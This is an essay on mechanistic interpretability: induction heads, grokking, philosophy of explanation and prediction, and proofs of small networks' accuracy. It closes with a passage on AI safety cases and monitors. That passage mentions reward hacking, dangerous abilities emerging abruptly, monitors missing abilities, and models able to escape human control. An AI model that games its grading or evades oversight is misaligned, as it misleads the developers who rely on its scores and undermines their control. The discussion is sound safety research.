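If induction heads cause the early gain in prediction, a model that starts with them should have the gain from the beginning. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, tested this in November 2026. They trained a "donor" model with 127 million weights on 100 million words of English, reset everything tied to its vocabulary, and trained it again on different English text. After 30 million words, it had a perplexity of 70.9, compared with 88.4 for a model that had started from random weights. (Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and lower is better.)

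They then copied only the donor's first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a random model. This recovered 79 per cent of the donor's advantage. Copying the first layer with six random heads recovered 37 per cent. When they kept the rest of the donor and replaced the circuit with random weights, only 6 per cent of the advantage remained.

The copied weights might have contained some knowledge of English, so Fittschen and colleagues also built a circuit by hand in a random model's weights, using a few measurements of the donor but none of its weights. This circuit recovered 102 per cent of the advantage. This is a successful intervention prediction that depended on knowing the circuit in detail.

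Copying the circuit required more detail than the usual description provides. The six heads recovered only 15 per cent when copied without the first layer. Previous-token heads attend by position, and in this model they rely on a constant signal from neurons in the first layer. Someone who copied only the previous-token and induction heads would have wrongly concluded that the circuit hardly matters.

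The donor's circuit also determined where induction heads would form. When the team trained the same randomly initialized model three times with different data orders and vocabularies, the three versions shared no induction heads. With the donor's circuit in place, the heads formed in nearly the same positions every time.

The best English donor's perplexity was 45 per cent lower than the random model's after 10 million words, but only about 1 per cent lower after 300 million. Most of this advantage disappeared when the ordinary model formed its own heads, between about 15 and 30 million words (21 to 42 million tokens).

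This last result is also an independent check on the timing law. The models had a batch size of 8 and a context size of 2,048, for which the law predicts that the change starts at 39 million tokens. That falls inside the observed period of change, so the prediction may be late by a factor of almost two. This is still a good result for models with a different architecture, vocabulary and dataset. But the settings were close to ones that Aoyama and colleagues had used, so it doesn't show that the law works for much larger batches or longer contexts.

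### Does the timing law depend on the circuit?

Aoyama and colleagues used their knowledge of induction heads to decide what to measure, but not to derive the law for ordinary text.

They also fitted a formula of the same form to copying accuracy, the share of repeated random tokens that a model predicts correctly. Measuring this doesn't require looking at attention heads. The exponents for updates changed to −0.59 for batch size and −0.80 for context size, and the R² on models left out of the fit was between 0.79 and 0.94, slightly better than for the heads. Someone could therefore have forecast the jump in copying about as well without knowing about induction heads.

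The effect of batch size may not be specific to copying. In an earlier study, two members of the team found a similar effect on the development of attention patterns that follow grammar. If many abilities appear sooner with larger batches, the law may largely describe how much a model learns from each update.

Muşat and colleagues' law is different because its exponent comes from the circuit. Matching takes time proportional to P², where P is the number of pairs, because averaging dilutes its signal twice, once in each layer. If researchers gave the network a working previous-token step from the start, by clamping it or using smeared keys, the signal would be diluted only once. By the same argument, matching should then take time proportional to P. The general idea that longer sequences are harder doesn't imply this change, so the experiment would test whether the circuit sets the timing.

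## How much does it matter that an explanation came after the facts?

An explanation that came after the facts can be right, but it is harder to check, because someone may have adjusted it until it fitted. The order hardly matters if there was little room for adjustment and the explanation also gets right some facts that nobody used in building it. Only parts of the accounts of grokking and induction heads meet this standard.

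The complaint about after-the-fact explanations mixes two questions. One is whether explaining an event requires being able to predict it. The other is whether evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it. A reader could answer no to the first and yes to the second. That reader would accept that Nanda and colleagues explained how their network adds, even though they couldn't forecast when it would grok, but would have more confidence in their account if it had predicted something.

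### Does explaining an event require being able to predict it?

The classic argument that this matters comes from Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*. Hempel treats an explanation as an argument from general laws and particular facts to the conclusion that an event happens. For example, the laws of motion and a cannonball's launch speed and angle imply where the ball will land. The same argument is a prediction before the ball lands and an explanation afterwards. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis.

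Like the work on grokking, one of Hempel's examples starts from a fact people already knew, that pumps could not raise water more than about 34 feet. Torricelli proposed that the weight of the air pushes the water up, so the water stops rising when its own pressure equals that of the air. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support only about 2.4 feet of it, which Torricelli confirmed. A few years later, Pascal's brother-in-law carried a column of mercury up a mountain and found that it became shorter, as the explanation implied.

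Hempel split the symmetry thesis into two claims. He defended the first, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had known the laws and facts in time. He conceded that the second, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, is doubtful. For example, a falling barometer lets us predict rain but doesn't explain it. Spectral entropy may likewise predict grokking without explaining it, since networks still grokked when Truong and colleagues kept the entropy from falling below its usual threshold.

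The philosopher Michael Scriven disputed Hempel's claim. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people who have had syphilis, but most people with syphilis never get it. Scriven argued that earlier syphilis explains a patient's paresis, even though a doctor who knew only about the syphilis should have predicted no paresis. Hempel replied that a necessary condition isn't enough for an explanation. Otherwise, one could explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes by pointing out that he had bought a ticket.

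Grokking raises the same problem. In one of Truong and colleagues' experiments, three of ten networks grokked at a weight decay of 2. If all three formed a Fourier circuit, the circuit would explain how they answer unseen questions. But it wouldn't explain why those three grokked and the other seven didn't, and Hempel's reply seems right on this point.

Scriven's other main example was evolution. Biologists can explain how a species came to exist even though nobody could have predicted its origin. Douglas (2009), in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, answers that evolutionary theory makes many predictions, including which kinds of fossil will turn up in rocks of a given age and how similar the genes of different species will be. However, these are not predictions of the events the theory explains.

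Douglas therefore replaces the symmetry thesis with a weaker requirement. A scientific explanation need not have been able to predict the event it explains, but it must help researchers make new, testable predictions. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots fails this requirement because it implies nothing about other animals. A feeling of understanding cannot replace testing such predictions. Douglas cites Trout's work on hindsight bias, which can make people overconfident in a story they would never have come up with before the event.

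The Fourier account meets Douglas's requirement, because it led researchers to look for waves in networks that multiply, and they found them. It doesn't meet Hempel's requirement if the event to explain is grokking at around epoch 10,000.

### Explanation as knowing what would have happened

In the early 2000s, James Woodward developed an influential alternative, the interventionist account of explanation. On this view, an explanation identifies what the outcome depends on and how it would have differed if some cause had been different. Holding the barometer's needle in place wouldn't stop the rain, so on this account the needle doesn't explain the rain.

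This kind of explanation doesn't require a forecast. A mechanic who finds a blocked fuel line can explain why a car stopped, because the car would have kept going if the line had been clear. The mechanic didn't need to be able to predict when the line would block.

Woodward's view also clarifies what each account of grokking explains. The Fourier account predicts how removing a frequency would change a finished network's answers. Varma and colleagues' efficiency theory predicts what would happen if someone removed most of the training examples. The two explanations are compatible because each covers a change that the other doesn't.

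Neither account does much to explain why a particular run grokked at epoch 10,000 rather than 6,000. To explain that, a researcher would need to know which changes would have made the run grok earlier or later, and by how much. Some of these changes are known. Kumar and colleagues, for example, could lengthen or shorten the delay by rescaling the network's output. On Woodward's view, this partly explains the delay, even though they made no forecast for any individual run.

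An interventionist explanation can still be wrong, and researchers can test it by making the change it describes. Ablations do this for finished networks, and experiments such as the one with smeared keys do it for training. Predictions about interventions are therefore much closer to the content of an explanation than timing forecasts are. An explanation hardly counts as one in Woodward's sense unless it predicts the effect of some change, whereas it may lack a timing forecast because it is about something else.

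### Does predicted evidence count for more?

Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory was built to fit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory cannot predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes merely impress the ignorant.

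Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, describe a scientist who secretly collects evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly "predicts" that evidence. Most people would say she has exaggerated the support for her theory. That judgment makes sense only if a theory gains more support from predicting evidence than from accommodating it.

Patrick Maher makes the same point with a thought experiment about coin flips. One person watches 99 flips, recites the results, and predicts that the next flip will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both end up with the same list, but the second person seems far more likely to be right about the last flip. Maher argues that this is because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method.

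Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 flips strictly alternate between heads and tails. In that version, it hardly matters who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. The regular waves in Nanda and colleagues' network resemble this sequence more than a random one. Someone who finds that five cosines closely fit the logits checked so far has good reason to expect the same pattern in the rest, even though nobody predicted it.

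Requiring predictions to come before the facts are known also has odd results. Astronomers knew about an irregularity in Mercury's orbit before Einstein's theory of gravity explained it. Elie Zahar argued that the irregularity could still count as a prediction because Einstein didn't use it to construct the theory. Philosophers call evidence use-novel if the theorist didn't use it this way, regardless of when it was discovered.

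John Worrall refined this by asking what the evidence is needed for. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can calculate it from the pattern the light makes after passing through two slits, but the fit to that pattern is then not evidence for the wave theory itself. It supports the version of the theory with that wavelength, but only if there are other reasons to believe that light is a wave. If the same wavelength then correctly gives the pattern for a single slit, that does support the wave theory.

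Peter Lipton prefers predictions because theorists may "fudge" a theory to fit awkward facts. For example, chemists once thought that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burn, some proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This saved the theory by adding an assumption that made little sense. Theorists may fudge a theory without noticing, but they can't fudge it to fit a result that isn't yet known.

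### A small example of overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) give a more precise reason in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. Measurements contain random errors, so a theory that matches them too closely has fitted the errors as well as the real pattern, and will do badly on new measurements.

In this invented example, the average delay before grokking is 2,000 steps divided by the weight decay, and chance typically adds or subtracts about 1,000 steps. A researcher who doesn't know this rule fits two formulas to five finished runs. One is a straight line with two adjustable constants. The other is a curve with five, enough to pass exactly through all five points. The table gives delays in thousands of steps.

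| 1 ÷ weight decay | Delay | Straight line | Five-constant curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.0 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 7.8 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 6 (new run) | about 12 | 11.4 | 38 |

The curve fits the old runs perfectly and is hopeless on the new one. The researcher could have guessed this without waiting for the new run by using the Akaike Information Criterion, which estimates how well a type of formula will predict new data:

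$$\text{score} = \ln \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version}) - k$$

Here k is the number of adjustable constants, and a higher score is better. If the random errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 steps, the logarithm is 1.8 lower for the line than for the curve, because the line misses most of the points slightly. But the penalty is 2 for the line and 5 for the curve, so the line scores 1.2 higher.

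Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Annie Accommodator uses all of it to build a theory, while Penny Predictor uses part of it and correctly predicts the rest. If both propose the same straight line, their theories are equally well supported. If they propose different formulas, anyone who can calculate each formula's score can ignore how the formulas came about. Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, but only to someone who can't see the formulas or doesn't know how the two scientists chose them.

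The same reasoning applies to the formulas for when grokking happens and when induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues' law for induction heads did well on models left out of the fit, so it isn't badly overfitted, regardless of when they thought of it. But neither that result nor a good score can show that the law works in very different settings.

### Objections to predictivism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Lee, and Douglas and Magnus, among the critics of the overfitting argument. The argument depends on comparing how likely certain results are if a theorist has balanced fit against simplicity with how likely they are if the theorist has overfitted. One objection is that there is no good reason to accept one of the comparisons it needs.

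Douglas and Magnus object that the argument is too narrow because it concerns the step from noisy measurements to a pattern, such as estimating the width of a desk from a tape measure. It applies much less to the step from a pattern to a theory that explains it. This limits its relevance to circuits, because a trained network's weights contain no measurement error and the main danger is choosing the wrong explanation for a real pattern.

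Other philosophers deny that prediction has any special weight. Colin Howson gives a counterexample in which an urn contains black and white tickets in unknown proportions. If 300 of 1,000 random draws are black, the hypothesis that about 30 per cent of the tickets are black has strong support, although it comes directly from the data. The data can support the hypothesis they produced because, given the background assumptions about random draws, the proportion of black tickets is the only number left to adjust.

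Howson offers another explanation for the apparent advantage of prediction. Suppose one theory implies a result, while another implies it only after someone sets an adjustable constant to the right value. Even if the two general theories were equally plausible at first, the adjusted version of the second is less plausible than the first, because it makes an additional claim about the constant's value. This is true regardless of whether the theory or the result came first.

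*The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* (Syrjänen, 2022) points out that predictivism seems to reward ignorance. A researcher who avoids looking at a result can later claim to have predicted it, while one who sensibly uses all the available evidence cannot. Syrjänen proposes judging a theory by its implications, for example by how specific they are and how many kinds of result they cover. Accommodation may even have an advantage. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2021) argues that data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated if the theory came afterwards.

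Most of these objections are to strong predictivism, the view that prediction is valuable in itself. Weak predictivism, the view that a successful prediction is a sign of some other good quality in the theory, is much less controversial. Douglas and Magnus defend a pluralist version in which prediction can be a sign of different qualities in different cases, such as a lack of overfitting or a lack of fudging. They concede that prediction would matter much less to someone with complete information, but point out that scientists never have it.

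Researchers who study neural networks have unusually full access to what they are explaining, since they can inspect every weight. But they can't learn from the weights which other explanations would fit equally well, or how many their colleagues tried and discarded. Successful predictions are therefore still useful, though they are not the only way to test an explanation.

### Testing the accounts of grokking and induction heads

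The Fourier account leaves little room to adjust its description of the finished network to fit the facts. It doesn't specify the key frequencies, so finding a particular set is no evidence for it. But once someone has read the frequencies from the embedding, the account implies a definite pattern in the logits, and that pattern could have been absent.

Nanda and colleagues had more freedom in explaining how the network came to grok than in describing the finished circuit. They divided the training run into phases differently in their two write-ups, and each version seemed to fit. The explanation therefore needs support from other runs much more than the description does.

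Some later accounts could also be adjusted. McCracken and colleagues broadened their theory as they worked, and Varma and colleagues' theory allowed semi-grokking without requiring it. But Reddy's simplified induction head had only two adjustable numbers, so it deserves some credit for reproducing several effects of the training data, even though those effects were already known.

Whether an ablation could have failed depends on which alternative explanation it is meant to rule out. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Removing the ten wave patterns from Nanda and colleagues' network was a severe test of whether the network relied on them, but a much less severe test of exactly how it combined them, as the rival explanations of the permutation networks show. The ablations of induction heads in small models could have failed, because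 a similar test did when Yin and Steinhardt applied it to few-shot learning in larger models.

Each account also fits some facts that played no part in building it. The best example for the Fourier account is the waves in networks that multiply, for induction heads it is the result with smeared keys, and for the efficiency theory it is ungrokking. Each success supports only the parts of the account that it depended on. For example, the result with smeared keys supports the idea that a model needs information about the previous token, but not the claim that induction heads do most of the few-shot learning in large models.

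### How interpretability researchers judge explanations

Some researchers have tried to turn ideas like these into standards for their field. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) include falsifiability in their definition of the field, so an explanation that makes no testable predictions doesn't qualify. An explanation must also be about the model itself, refer to real parts of it, and trace a causal chain step by step.

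The efficiency theory isn't a mechanistic explanation by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition because, they say, it relies on a hypothesised measure, efficiency, rather than on real parts of the network. Yet it led to one of the clearest new predictions in grokking research, ungrokking. Identifying real parts is a reasonable goal, but an explanation that doesn't identify them can still predict training better than one that does.

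Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), proposes a list of explanatory virtues, qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. It distinguishes accuracy, how well an explanation fits the data available when someone devised it, from fruitfulness, how well it fits later data. An explanation can be accurate without being fruitful, just as a network can have high training accuracy and low test accuracy.

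Another virtue is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if small changes to it would only make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as a local maximum of

$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{explanation}) - k(\text{explanation})$$

where k now measures the explanation's complexity. This has the same form as Akaike's score, but it is harder to use. Anyone can count the constants in a formula. There is no agreed way to measure the complexity of the claim that a network adds by rotation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi list this as an open problem. Until someone solves it, researchers can't do for circuits what Annie and Penny's colleagues could do for curves, which is to calculate the scores and ignore the history.

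In small networks, one method comes close to judging an explanation regardless of when anyone thought of it. Researchers use the explanation to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy, as Wu and colleagues did for permutation networks. A better explanation should give a higher guaranteed accuracy, a shorter proof, or both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the method promising, but say nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

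They rate circuit analysis overall as strong on falsifiability but weak on fruitfulness and unification (explaining many things with the same few ideas). They also find that there are often no general laws about which circuits a network is likely to contain. The work on induction heads is a partial exception, since models seem to reuse these heads for many tasks. But the criticism fits the results on modular arithmetic, where changing the attention was enough to change the pattern in the logits.

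### Physics or biology?

Simon and colleagues would look for those laws in what they call learning mechanics, a mathematical theory of training modelled on physics. It would start from the basic equations of training and predict averages and totals quantitatively, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. They also want to state explicitly where the theory stops working.

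Theory can already predict something useful about networks that nobody has trained yet, without knowledge of any circuit. One example is the best learning rate (the size of each training step), which usually changes as a network gets wider. Engineers would otherwise have to search for it again in each large model, but theorists worked out how to rescale a network so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can now find it in a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and use it in a wide one.

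But learning mechanics is still mostly a plan. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can reliably predict how quickly the loss will fall as realistic models get larger, although researchers can fit a curve to the results afterwards. They also expect a theory of large language models to take a long time to develop.

By comparison, they call mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" and liken it to biology, though not to dismiss it. We can't learn what a particular part of a network means or does from a theory of averages, just as a doctor can't learn what a kidney is for from physics alone. They also credit interpretability with finding things for theorists to explain, including induction heads and the waves in arithmetic networks. Muşat and colleagues, for example, could hardly have derived how the formation time grows with sequence length if nobody had described the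 circuit.

Biologists can explain how an organism works even though much of it depends on accidents. Nobody could have predicted the exact route of every blood vessel in a particular body, but anatomists can say what the vessels do, find similar ones in other bodies, and tell a surgeon what will happen if one is cut. A network's key frequencies are also accidental, because they depend on its random starting weights, so it would be unreasonable to reject the Fourier account for failing to predict them.

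Douglas notes that knowing a biological mechanism also lets scientists suggest interventions and, if one fails, work out which part was responsible. Similarly, when Fittschen and colleagues found that copying induction heads alone into a new model achieved little, they could trace the problem to a missing signal from the first layer because they understood the parts. They couldn't have learned this from a curve relating batch size to timing.

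However, biologists compare many specimens rather than relying on one dissection, and they use their explanations to predict what they will find in the next one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that interpretability could become a catalogue of features, like a list of beetle species with no account of how they evolved. Simon and colleagues think a theory of training could explain why networks have the circuits they do, as evolution explains why organisms have the parts they do.

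Interpretability researchers also have less excuse than biologists for leaving such questions open. Biologists can't rerun evolution with one thing changed, but researchers can retrain a small network from the same starting weights with less data, a different architecture or part of the circuit already in place. They have done this for several of the accounts of grokking and induction heads, often with informative results. If neither predicts the effects of such changes, an account of how a small network learns is therefore weaker than a comparable account in biology, where the experiment may be impossible.

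## Can an explanation without forecasts give assurance about a trained network?

An explanation that forecast nothing can still give some assurance about a trained network, because researchers can use it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. The only whole networks they have done this for so far are tiny, and the accuracy they can prove is often well below the actual accuracy.

The best defence of explaining a network after training is that people will use the finished network, not the training run. A surveyor can judge whether a house is sound without having predicted how long it would take to build. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether a network adds correctly doesn't need a forecast of when it would learn to.

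### From an explanation to a proof

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input and count the right answers. Nanda and colleagues' network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so this is quick and doesn't require the Fourier account. But a network that takes twenty whole numbers from 0 to 63 has about 10³⁶ possible inputs, far too many to check.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations to write shorter proofs. Each proof has two parts. One is a calculation, C, that turns a network's weights into a number. The other is a general argument that, for any network M of the same design, this number is never higher than the true accuracy:

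$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M)$$

Researchers use the explanation to decide what to calculate and what to approximate. Running the calculation on a particular network then gives a proven lower bound. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is still true, but probably too low to be useful.

Suppose a network receives two different digits and must choose the larger. It scores each digit, subtracts the second score from the first, and chooses the first digit if the result is positive. Someone explains the network's behavior by proposing that each score roughly equals the digit.

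The 20 possible scores, read from the weights, are off by at most 0.7 for the first digit and 0.6 for the second. The difference between the two scores can therefore be off by at most 1.3, so the network must be right whenever the digits differ by two or more, which is the case for 72 of the 90 possible pairs.

| Proof | Work | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Read the scores | 20 readings | 80% |
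| Read the scores and run the 18 pairs of neighbouring digits | 20 readings, 18 runs | 100% |
| Run every pair | 90 runs | 100% |

The shortest proof gives a low accuracy figure because it has to allow for the two largest errors occurring in the same pair and both favouring the wrong digit. But it saves more work as the number of inputs grows. For whole numbers up to 999, someone could read 2,000 scores instead of running the network on 999,000 pairs. If the errors were no larger, those scores would prove an accuracy of 99.8 per cent.

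### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLP layers. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 41, and the others are much smaller, 41 gets about 77 per cent of the attention.

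The team tried 102 proof strategies on every network. The table gives average results for three of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also work out the worst case for each part separately | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on the fact that the network averages what it copies, weighted by attention. A mixture of distracting numbers therefore can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. To prove that the network is right about 12, 30, 50, 7, it is enough to check inputs that have 50 as their largest number, end in 7 and don't contain both 12 and 30.

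The third proof uses more of the explanation, including the fact that attention hardly depends on the last number. This makes it possible to examine parts of the network separately, but the worst cases for different parts may never occur together, so the bound is lower.

The method is most impressive on longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of twenty numbers, testing every possible input would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The second kind of proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 per cent accuracy on average.

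However, testing these networks on random inputs gives an estimate of 99.5 per cent, which is much closer to their true accuracy. Someone who only wants to know the average accuracy would do better with random tests, despite the small risk of an unlucky sample.

Understanding the structure could be more useful for failures too rare to appear in tests. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions are all met, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find a case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results. Gross and colleagues' bounds are far too loose for such rare failures, since a guarantee of 88.4 per cent accuracy allows failure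 on about one input in nine.

### Small errors that might add up

The main obstacle to assurance is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. In the table of numbers that determines attention, the strongest pattern, which depends on the size of the number attended to, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the other patterns causes little error.

But this table is the product of four others, and multiplying them out takes time. A shorter proof would simplify each of the four first, but it would then have to allow for the resulting small errors combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound useless.

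They call the problem compounding structureless noise, and they suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. If so, researchers could understand everything important about a network and still be unable to write a short proof of its accuracy.

### The neurons in modular addition

Nanda and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of the neurons in their modular addition network, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out this step for a network that adds modulo 59 using the Pizza algorithm, where the neurons must double the angle of the midpoint.

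Each neuron shifts the incoming wave by its own angle, φ, and shifts its effect on the logits by almost exactly 2φ. The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their effects approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

ReLU sets a neuron's negative values to zero, and k is the frequency, including the factor of 2π/59. This is like estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one for each neuron. The result is highest when c is the right answer.

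Yip and colleagues used this explanation to bound the difference between the sum and the integral without running the network on every input. For the four key frequencies, they proved that the error is at most 48 to 70 per cent of the integral's average size. The actual error is 3 to 5 per cent.

They count any bound below 100 per cent as meaningful, but this is a low standard because a naive calculation already gives 85 per cent. In other networks where the neurons closely approximated the integral, their method typically gave a bound of 40 per cent. That improvement is better evidence that the explanation is useful.

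Their bound covers one step of the computation and guarantees nothing about the network's accuracy, which anyone can measure by running the network on all 3,481 inputs. It does give a reason why the neurons double the angle, whereas Zhong and colleagues had only found that they do by checking every input.

Yip and colleagues also found that the Pizza formula was incomplete. It explained 86 per cent of the variance in the network's full logits, while the Clock formula explained 98 per cent. Most neurons also respond weakly to a wave at twice their main frequency. This response supports the right answer when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza method is weakest.

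### Larger models

Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each task and type of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes automating them with a crosscoder, an extra network that describes activity in many layers with a single list of features. In a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers of neurons. It did not do so for the whole model, because the proof approximates each neuron's behaviour using one feature at a time and the errors from features acting together are too large.

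The largest model in this work is Gemma 2 2B, with about two billion weights, but the proofs for it don't concern accuracy. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the simpler stand-ins that researchers often use to interpret a model's layers. They prove how much a stand-in can differ from the real layer for inputs close to a given sentence, such as the same sentence with some words replaced by synonyms.

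In GPT-2, the difference was substantial in every layer and larger in the later ones. Retraining one stand-in reduced the proven limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of its twenty most active features were certain to stay in the top twenty when the wording changed. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changed its predicted next word 21 per cent of the time when they replaced one word with a synonym. They have not yet managed to combine the results for separate layers into a guarantee for a whole model.

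ARC, which funded Gross and colleagues' project, now aims for estimates rather than proofs. It wants to deduce a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as random testing could with the same computing power. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieved this for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. But the weights were random, so the networks had no learned mechanism to explain.

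Trained networks are much harder to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, and the largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have put substantial effort into one with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers, but they still can't explain its accuracy.

They did succeed with a 10-weight network that does the same for two numbers. They deduced from its weights that it makes about one error in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples to estimate the error rate as precisely.

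### What a bound adds to ablation

Ablations usually set the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out to zero or an average, but a proof has to allow for those parts reducing performance as much as they could on any of the stated inputs. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case treatment "pessimal ablation".

Removing the part of attention that depends on the order of the input numbers left average accuracy at about 99.9 per cent. This supported the explanation, in which order doesn't matter. Yet the proofs that relied most heavily on the explanation guaranteed only about 70 per cent accuracy or less. The ablation showed that the network works without one part, but not that the explanation of the remaining parts was complete enough to account for the network's accuracy.

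A bound can also distinguish between rival explanations that pass the same ablations, as it did for the permutation networks. But a low bound doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because a better proof may raise the bound. Gross and colleagues raised one bound from 35 to 70 per cent, for the same networks and with about as much computation, by separating a quantity's average from its variation before working out the worst case.

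### When the inputs or weights change

Gross and colleagues' bounds assume that every sequence of numbers is equally likely. A network with a proven accuracy of 95 per cent could fail most of the time for a user whose questions all come from the other 5 per cent of inputs. The method allows for other mixes of inputs, but someone has to specify the mix. Nobody has an exact description of what people will ask a language model, or a formal definition of a good answer to every question.

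A bound also stops applying as soon as training changes the weights. Suppose the invented network that compares digits is trained further, and its largest errors grow from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.9 and 1.2. The proof then covers only digits that differ by at least three, and the guarantee falls from 80 to 62 per cent.

Researchers can easily update this bound by reading the scores again, because the general argument applies to any weights. Gross and colleagues reused their proofs this way on all 151 networks. But if further training gives a network a different mechanism, the old calculation may guarantee almost nothing, even if the network is still accurate. Researchers would need a new explanation.

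A bound also can't show whether a network will stay accurate if training continues. Before Varma and colleagues cut the training data, someone could have proved that their network added correctly, but the network later lost this ability. Their efficiency theory predicted that this would happen with less data. Explaining a network only after the fact is therefore easiest to defend when nobody will train it again, because a developer deciding whether to continue training needs a prediction.

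A researcher at ARC doubts that studying the weights will always be enough to explain even a finished network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's mechanism were hidden this well in its weights, explaining it after training would be hopeless. ARC therefore hopes to record structure as it forms during training.

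This argument is about the worst case, and researchers could interpret the networks after they grokked. But ARC's plan would need measurements that work before anyone has seen the finished circuit. Restricted and excluded loss, as Nanda and colleagues defined them, can't be computed until the circuit is known.

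## What can a safety argument take from these accounts?

A safety argument can use these accounts mainly to support claims about how a trained network works now, and much less to support claims about what will happen if training continues. No successful prediction about grokking or induction heads gave the time when a previously unseen ability would appear. A monitor built to detect one circuit can also miss an ability that a different circuit produces.

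### What the argument has to establish

Safety arguments, often called safety cases, come from industries in which a failure could kill people or destroy property. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines one as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, during training or in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a similar definition from older industries that limits the argument to one application and one operating environment. An argument that a model is safe for translating letters therefore doesn't cover using it to run a power station.

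AISI says elsewhere that a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. Mechanistic accounts could help with the argument. For example, if a model passed every test last week, its developer still needs a reason to conclude that it will behave well next month, on different inputs and after more training.

When AISI published its definition, it thought developers could argue from tests alone, because the models of that time weren't capable enough to escape human control. For a more capable model that is still in training, a developer may need to establish three claims:

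1. No dangerous ability will appear before the next round of tests.
2. If one does appear, a monitor will detect it.
3. The present model works as its developers describe.

### The hope in 2022 and 2023

The researchers who studied induction heads and grokking hoped their work would help with such claims. Olsson and colleagues warned that "undesired or dangerous behavior could emerge abruptly" and gave the example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading rather than doing the task. They hoped to learn lessons from studying one phase change "up close" that would also apply to future systems.

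"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives a second reason to study in-context learning: it makes a model's behaviour after a long prompt harder to anticipate. The paper also mentions that a future model might learn or pursue something undesirable within a single prompt, without any change to its weights.

Nanda and colleagues cited Pan and colleagues, who found that reward hacking appeared after the number of weights increased by as little as 30 per cent. They noted that a language model's overall loss falls smoothly with size even when its scores on many tests jump, so the loss doesn't explain the jumps. They thought progress measures could help researchers understand and predict the jumps.

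### Will a dangerous ability appear before the next test?

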